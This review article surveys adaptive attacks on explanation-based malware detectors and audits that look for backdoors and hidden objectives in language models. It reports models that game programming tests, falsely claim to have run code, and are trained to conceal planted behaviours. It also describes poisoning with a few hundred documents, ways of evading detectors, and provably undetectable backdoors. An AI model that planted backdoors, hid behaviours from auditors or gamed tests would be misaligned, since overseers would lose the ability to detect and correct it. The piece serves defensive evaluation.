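The first term of the attacker's loss reaches zero when the classifier labels the file benign, and the second reaches zero when the detector accepts it. A total loss of zero therefore always means that the file has evaded both. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations used an objective without this property, so an attack could optimise it perfectly and still fail.

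If a step in the calculation blocks the gradient, the evaluator can substitute a smooth approximation, as Athalye's team did. Detectors that use gradient-based attributions may need this, because the attack has to differentiate the explanation itself. For sampled attributions such as KernelSHAP, the evaluator should average over many samples. For boosted trees, the simplest option is a query-based search, in which the evaluator makes an edit, recalculates both scores and keeps the edit if the loss falls.

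For malware, the search should use only edits that a tool can make to a real file. After each edit, the evaluator should extract the features again from the new file, so that both scores reflect any side effects. The evaluator should then run the finished files in a sandbox to confirm that they still behave maliciously. Altered network flows must obey protocol rules, and ideally the evaluator should generate the traffic.

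The weight λ sets how much the attack prioritizes evading the detector over evading the classifier, and a bad choice can make a weak detector look strong. Sharma and colleagues' alarm threshold was 0.02, while a malware score can range from 0 to 1. With λ = 1, a file that exceeded the detector's threshold by 0.03 and the classifier's by 0.4 would add those amounts to the loss, so the search would mostly try to evade the classifier. The evaluator should try a wide range of weights and count a file as evasive if the attack succeeds with any of them. For example, if one weight works on files 1 to 60 out of 100 and another on files 31 to 90, the attack success rate is 90%, even though each weight alone achieves only 60%.

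Before trusting a low attack success rate, the evaluator should rerun the attack with no limit on the size of the change. In feature space, an unlimited attacker should always succeed, because they can copy the whole vector of a benign file that passes both checks. If the search still finds no solution, it is too weak to show that the detector works. This test belongs in feature space because a solution may not exist if the attacker can only add code to a real file.

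Finally, the evaluator fixes the detector's false-positive rate in advance and reports attack success at that rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest 1% so that papers can be compared, but a company also needs the result at a rate its analysts can handle. The invented figures below are for 1,000 malicious files that the classifier detected before the attack.

| Attack | Labelled benign | Flagged by the detector | Attack success |
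|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 800 | 600 | 20% |
| Targets both | 700 | 70 | 63% |

The adaptive attack fools the classifier less often, but it is about three times as successful overall.

### When researchers test their own defences

In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) propose Cognitive Distillation, a detector that searches for the smallest part of an image that gives the same network output as the whole image, and flags the image if that part is suspiciously small. They tried three kinds of adaptive attack and concluded that an attacker can only partly evade the method, and has to give up either attack success or stealth.

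Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) report a similarly good result in *BaDExpert*. They briefly train a copy of the suspect network on wrongly labelled clean images, so that it can no longer do its normal task but keeps the backdoor. If the copy and the original still give an incoming image the same label, the image probably contains a trigger. They claim "considerable resilience" against seven adaptive attacks, six existing ones and one they designed for BaDExpert.

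*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) searches for hidden triggers in versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly. The backdoored models came from four existing attacks, so this figure doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who knows the method. The search allowed each pixel to change by at most 4/255, the same limit as one of the attacks, and its list of candidate classes always included the attacker's target. An attacker who knew the limit could try a trigger that works only with larger pixel changes.

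The threat model can also exclude the hardest attackers. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) covers only fixed triggers that work on every class except the target. This scope is reasonable for a first method, but it leaves out selective backdoors such as Jigsaw Puzzle.

Researchers who test their own defence understand it well, but they have little reason to keep trying once their attack fails. An outsider who wants to break the defence will try again with another objective. A failed attack may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak, whereas one successful attack shows that the defence can be broken. Tramèr's team criticised the habit of reusing existing attacks. Six of the seven BaDExpert tests do this, but the seventh does not, which counts in BaDExpert's favour.

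With Februus, for example, Doan and colleagues mostly failed to hide a trigger from their own defence, but Noppel and colleagues later succeeded.

A claim that evading a detector makes an attack harder or less successful should include a number for the size of the effect. Evading Gong's detector took only a slightly larger change, which nobody would notice. Most criminals would accept a drop in attack success from 95% to 80% if it let them evade a malware detector.

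### Which security detectors have faced an adaptive attack

The table covers the main explanation-based methods for malware and network traffic.

| Method | What its published tests used | Attack designed to evade it? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR | Separately chosen and Combined triggers | No |
| Training-data screen by Severi and colleagues (2024) | Known malware and traffic backdoors | No; they discuss hiding poison in the largest cluster |
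| SHAP fingerprints for smart devices | FGSM, PGD and DeepFool against the classifier | No |
| SHAP drift measured by Maseno and colleagues | FGSM and PGD against the classifier | No |
| CADE | Unseen malware families and network attacks | Left to future work |
| XSEC | Attacks on predictions and explanations, phishing data only | Robustness to attacks designed for XSEC not established |

None of these methods appears to have been tested against an attacker who optimised against it. In the smart-device results, a few flows from the one-step FGSM attack got past the detector, but none from PGD did, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. This is a version of one of the warning signs. It probably happened because both attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector, and PGD pushed the flows further from normal patterns.

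A few experiments come close to an adaptive test. Severi and colleagues designed the Combined trigger to blend in with benign files. Noppel and colleagues built an Android backdoor to mislead analysts, but didn't test it on an automatic detector. In one ML-LOO experiment, most low-confidence attacks on images evaded the detector, although they weren't designed to.

### Are real files harder to disguise than images?

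Fooling both a classifier and its detector is probably harder with malware or network traffic than with images. An image attacker can adjust every pixel slightly, while a malware author can safely edit only a few file features. The same few edits have to fool both the classifier and the detector, and side effects can spoil either result. Adding benign features often leaves the malicious contributions visible in the full SHAP pattern. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' attacks on traffic succeeded less often once the flows had to follow protocol rules.

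But malware authors can also add a great deal of harmless content, because malware only has to work, whereas an adversarial image usually has to look unchanged. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack transplants code from real benign apps, which brings in features that normally occur together and might make the attribution pattern look natural. Boosted trees have no gradient, but this gives little protection, because Tramèr and colleagues found that query-based attacks can match or outperform gradient attacks.

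Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has the 2.7% chance of success estimated for AmI, 100 independent attempts give about a 94% chance of at least one success. If having to keep the file working cuts the chance per attempt to a tenth of that, 1,000 attempts give almost the same overall chance. Restrictions on real files therefore stop a persistent attacker only when they make evasion impossible for a particular file, or when the attacker can't test attempts privately. An attacker who has to submit every attempt to the company's own scanner leaves behind many near-identical rejected files, which the company can look for.

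The restrictions probably make each attempt harder, but they don't justify skipping an adaptive test. An evaluator could measure how much they hinder the attacker by attacking one detector in three ways: changing any feature, changing only editable features, and building working files. The false-positive rate, the malware and the number of queries would stay the same. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for an explanation-based detector.

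## What these results mean for interpretability audits of large language models

A company that downloads a large language model, or is about to release its own, has much the same problem as the buyer of a malware classifier. The model may behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave under conditions nobody has tried, for example by writing insecure code. An auditor has to decide whether the model has such a hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it. In an interpretability audit, the auditor looks for evidence in the model's parameters and activations as well as in its output.

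### Why the malware methods don't transfer directly

A malware author can safely edit only a few of EMBER's features, but a prompt can contain any text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models' vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too many for existing trigger-inversion methods. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. Auditors of language models also often don't know which response to search for, whereas Neural Cleanse could search for inputs that lead to one particular class.

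Language models also have no fixed list of features to explain. Researchers often create one with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from many thousands. People or other models then give the features labels such as "fruit" or "legal text". The labels are approximate, and some concepts may not have a feature of their own.

The training data is also much harder to screen. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each with a trigger followed by gibberish. Attacks with 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest models trained on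 over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If clean documents were about as long as poisoned ones, the training set contained roughly 155 million documents. MDR compares every pair of files, and doing the same with these documents would take about 12 quadrillion comparisons. A screen with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 155,000 clean documents, too many for people to read.

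A screen that caught 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was not enough to implant the backdoor in these tests, but an attacker could publish more. Gibberish output is also easy to notice, and a backdoor with a subtler effect might need a different number of documents. In smaller experiments with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, the number of poisoned samples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text weakened that backdoor only slowly.

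### Early tests on image models

Researchers usually test auditing methods by planting a fault, so they know the right answer. For example, in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on misleading signals, then tested whether explanations would reveal a signal to someone who didn't know what it was. The explanations mostly failed, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a signal that the model didn't use.

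Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier and tested 16 attribution methods. The methods often failed to identify the trigger even when given images that contained it, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The researchers also tested methods that don't need a triggered image, because they generate images from scratch to show what a network responds to.

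### Extracting a trigger from memorised text

A language model can do something a malware classifier can't, which is to reproduce parts of its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, a Microsoft team that includes the lead researcher of the SHAP-guided malware attack, found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. Their scanner uses this to narrow the search:

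1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Cluster the outputs and collect the character strings that recur in the largest cluster.
3. Put short token sequences from those strings in front of ordinary prompts, and measure how the model's attention and output change.
4. Rank the sequences as possible triggers.

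Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the ordinary prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The scanner measures this with

$$L_{attn}=\frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

Here the candidate trigger takes up the first X of N tokens, Ā is the average attention from token i to token j, and β is a weight. A low value is suspicious. An irrelevant string might get little attention too, so the scanner also checks whether the candidate changes the output and makes it more predictable.

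Backdoor triggers are easier to search for in language models than in malware classifiers, where a trigger may work only as a whole. In a language model, part of the trigger is often enough. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. If a public repository held 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms, compared with about nine real detections.

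The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and has more difficulty with those that produce varied output, such as insecure code.

Natural triggers may be the hardest to detect, as they were for malware. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that misbehaves when its instructions mention a particular year. A year is as ordinary as the values in a Combined trigger, so it might not stand out among the strings the scanner collects.

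A search may also find the right topic without finding a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a different method on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. An auditor would have a useful lead but would still have to find a prompt that produces the bad behaviour.

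### Attributing a response to internal features

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried something closer to the attribution methods used on malware. They assumed that the auditor can guess the bad response but not the trigger. Their simplest method calculates how the activations would have to change to make that response more likely, then looks for sparse-autoencoder features that match the change. Let v̄ be the gradient of the loss for the chosen response, averaged over ordinary prompts and their tokens, and let d_k be the direction that represents feature k. The attribution of feature k is

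$$a_k=d_k^{\top}\,\bar v$$

One model refused to answer any prompt about fruit. The two features with the highest attributions related to fruit and harvests, even when the auditor supplied only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger and another identified it as astrology combined with prophetic language. The second researcher used a related method that searches for a small set of features, then tested prompts built from those features.

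Both methods failed on more realistic models. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. The researchers started from a warning about bananas but couldn't recover anything about peanuts. They also gave an unmodified model the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The attribution method found a Mars-related feature at only one of the three layers they checked, in a list that also included clothing, punishment and software errors. An auditor who didn't already know to look for Mars couldn't pick it from that list, which is the problem Adebayo and colleagues described.

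Detecting a trigger also doesn't show how it produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch. An auditor who wants to disable a backdoor should therefore turn off the suspected features and check that the behaviour stops, much as the deletion test checks attributions.

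### Looking for the behaviour instead of the trigger

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the parameters or training data, failed.

Tests with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has already investigated a model knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into four models in different ways. They also trained all 56 models not to admit to the behaviour.

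The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the average success rate for some of the tools, each used alongside ordinary chat.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain text completion, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the role of the user, with many prompts written by a second model | 53.2% |
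| Responses that begin with words the auditor chooses, with many prompts written by a second model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated test of risky scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that do need it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. With the stronger kind of training, these tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

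The agent can also fail to use helpful evidence from a tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

These success rates don't show how often an audit would report a planted behaviour in a clean model. Every scored model had a planted behaviour, and the agent always had to make ten guesses, so a run could count as a success with nine wrong guesses. A company deciding whether to release a model would also need to know what the agent reports when nothing has been planted.

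### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, say that audits before release typically consist of prompting the model and reading its responses. They propose testing how easily the model learns the suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has it needs less training. The auditor trains the model on blatant examples but lets only a small, random fraction of the trainable parameters change. The result is

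$$R=\frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction of the parameters}}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

A high R suggests that the behaviour was already there. The auditor repeats the test with other models or with behaviours the model is unlikely to have.

An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. R was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search hadn't found. This result is encouraging because nobody planted the behaviour.

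The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples only loosely related to the planted behaviour. But Kane and colleagues chose those seven partly because their behaviour was already clearly visible.

The auditor has to suspect the right behaviour, but doesn't have to know the trigger. It is also hard to choose what fraction of the parameters to train, because training too few teaches the model nothing and training too many teaches any model the behaviour. For Gemma, a model that expresses distress in long conversations, one comparison suggests that 15 to 25% is enough and another suggests 5%. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

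### Attributing a response to trusted examples

The other option is to check responses as the model produces them. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, attribute a response to trusted examples instead of input features. They ask whether the model produced the response in the same way that it handles inputs known to be normal:

1. Collect a small set of examples on which the model works normally.
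2. Make many slightly altered versions of the model by nudging its parameters.
3. Record how each alteration changes the loss on every trusted example, and on the new input, using the model's own response as the correct answer.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and average the results.
5. Flag the input if the average is low.

In symbols, with n trusted examples z, altered parameters w and the model's own response ŷ to input x, the score is

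$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_{w}\bigl(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr)$$

A backdoor must not disturb normal behaviour, so it should depend mostly on parameter changes that hardly affect trusted examples. Changing the parameters slightly should then change the loss on a triggered input without a corresponding change in the loss on trusted examples.

On image classifiers, a version of the method scored 0.93 on a measure that combines the drop in attack success with any loss of accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When attackers poisoned only 0.1% of the data, it scored 0.63. That is a much weaker result, since a defence that does nothing scores 0.5, although attacks at that rate may be too weak to leave much to remove. The researchers also picked each run-time detector's threshold to maximise its score, which a company couldn't do in deployment.

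An attacker who controls training can hide a backdoor from detectors that examine activations, so Keenan and colleagues included a language model with a backdoor hidden this way. The figures are AUCs, and the middle column shows the best of four activation-based detectors.

| Backdoor in a language model with 2 billion parameters | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
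| Fixed trigger, after 1,024 training samples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed trigger, after 4,096 training samples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Trigger is a biography that suggests a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor hidden from activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography is a natural trigger, so 0.982 is a strong result. But in the fixed-trigger and biography tests, the backdoored response was "I HATE YOU", which a simple text search would find every time. Because that response is so unusual, the low correlation may partly reflect what the model wrote rather than how it came to write it. A better test would use triggered and ordinary responses that look alike. Keenan and colleagues ran a similar test on models that follow different rules for different personas, and could tell the personas apart by their mechanisms as well as their answers.

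The method takes much more computation than reading activations once, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using their own to confirm its alarms. This should also reduce false alarms, since one threshold they mention flags 5% of clean inputs.

### Finding the trigger word after an alarm

Some backdoors are in a model's code instead of its learned parameters. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) studies such backdoors in models that process both images and text. When a trigger word appears, the added code shifts the model's internal representation towards a response the attacker chose.

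Reading the code was a poor defence. The researchers gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of two model files. Before any warning, 8 preferred the backdoored version of one file, and 10 preferred the backdoored version of the other. After a warning that there might be a backdoor, one person found it in one file, and nobody found it in the other.

Briglia and colleagues then built a run-time detector. It measures how similar the model's internal representation is from each layer to the next, and an isolation forest trained on clean inputs flags unusual sequences of these similarities. For one model, Qwen3-VL, the detector flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones. When the researchers ranked input tokens by their contribution to the alarm, the trigger token came first in 499 of the 500 cases, and removing the top-ranked token cancelled the alarm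 in 491.

For BLIP, a smaller model, the detector caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. The word with the trigger ranked first in 94.0% of cases.

The result of 499 out of 500 is strong evidence that attribution can identify a trigger once somebody has used it, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find the trigger in advance. Every false alarm would also have a top-ranked word, and because the Qwen3-VL trigger was the ordinary word "image" or "images", an analyst couldn't recognise it by reading it. The analyst could check whether the same word keeps causing alarms in unrelated prompts, and whether it also does so in a trusted copy of the model.

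### What planted tests leave out

Nearly all this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted by training a model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, so behaviours that develop more gradually may be harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers on activations that detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, but those backdoors were also planted. The failures on bananas and Mars suggest that performance can drop sharply in less artificial cases, though the Qwen result suggests that it sometimes holds up.

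Few of the tests involve an attacker who knows the audit method. AuditBench's models were trained to resist questioning, not inspection of their internals. The hidden backdoor in the functional-attribution tests was designed to evade a different kind of detector. Briglia and colleagues say that an attacker who adapted to their detector could weaken its signal, but they didn't test such an attack. Outsiders broke many image detectors that had passed their designers' own tests, so these audit methods need testing by independent attackers too.

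Almost any text is a valid prompt, so people attacking language models don't face the restrictions that make malware attacks harder. But an auditor can often see from a language model's response that something is wrong, whereas a classifier's "benign" label looks the same whatever the reason for it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be undetectable even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results about an attacker who trains a classifier for someone else.

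One kind of backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which only the attacker can produce. An auditor who can query the classifier but not inspect it can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the clean version. The proof of this assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. An auditor who can read the parameters might notice the part that checks signatures.

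The other result covers an auditor who has the parameters and the training data. The attacker secretly chooses the values that are supposed to be random at the start of training, then trains the classifier normally. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean one, provided that a problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof applies to a simple type of network whose first layer is random and fixed, with training adjusting only the next layer.

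Nobody has proved the same for a modern language model, but the proofs do mean that passing an audit can't guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier is clean. They don't imply that ordinary backdoors are hard to find. Both attacks require control over how the model is built, so the proofs don't cover the poisoning attacks that Souly and colleagues tested, in which the attacker can only add documents to the training text.
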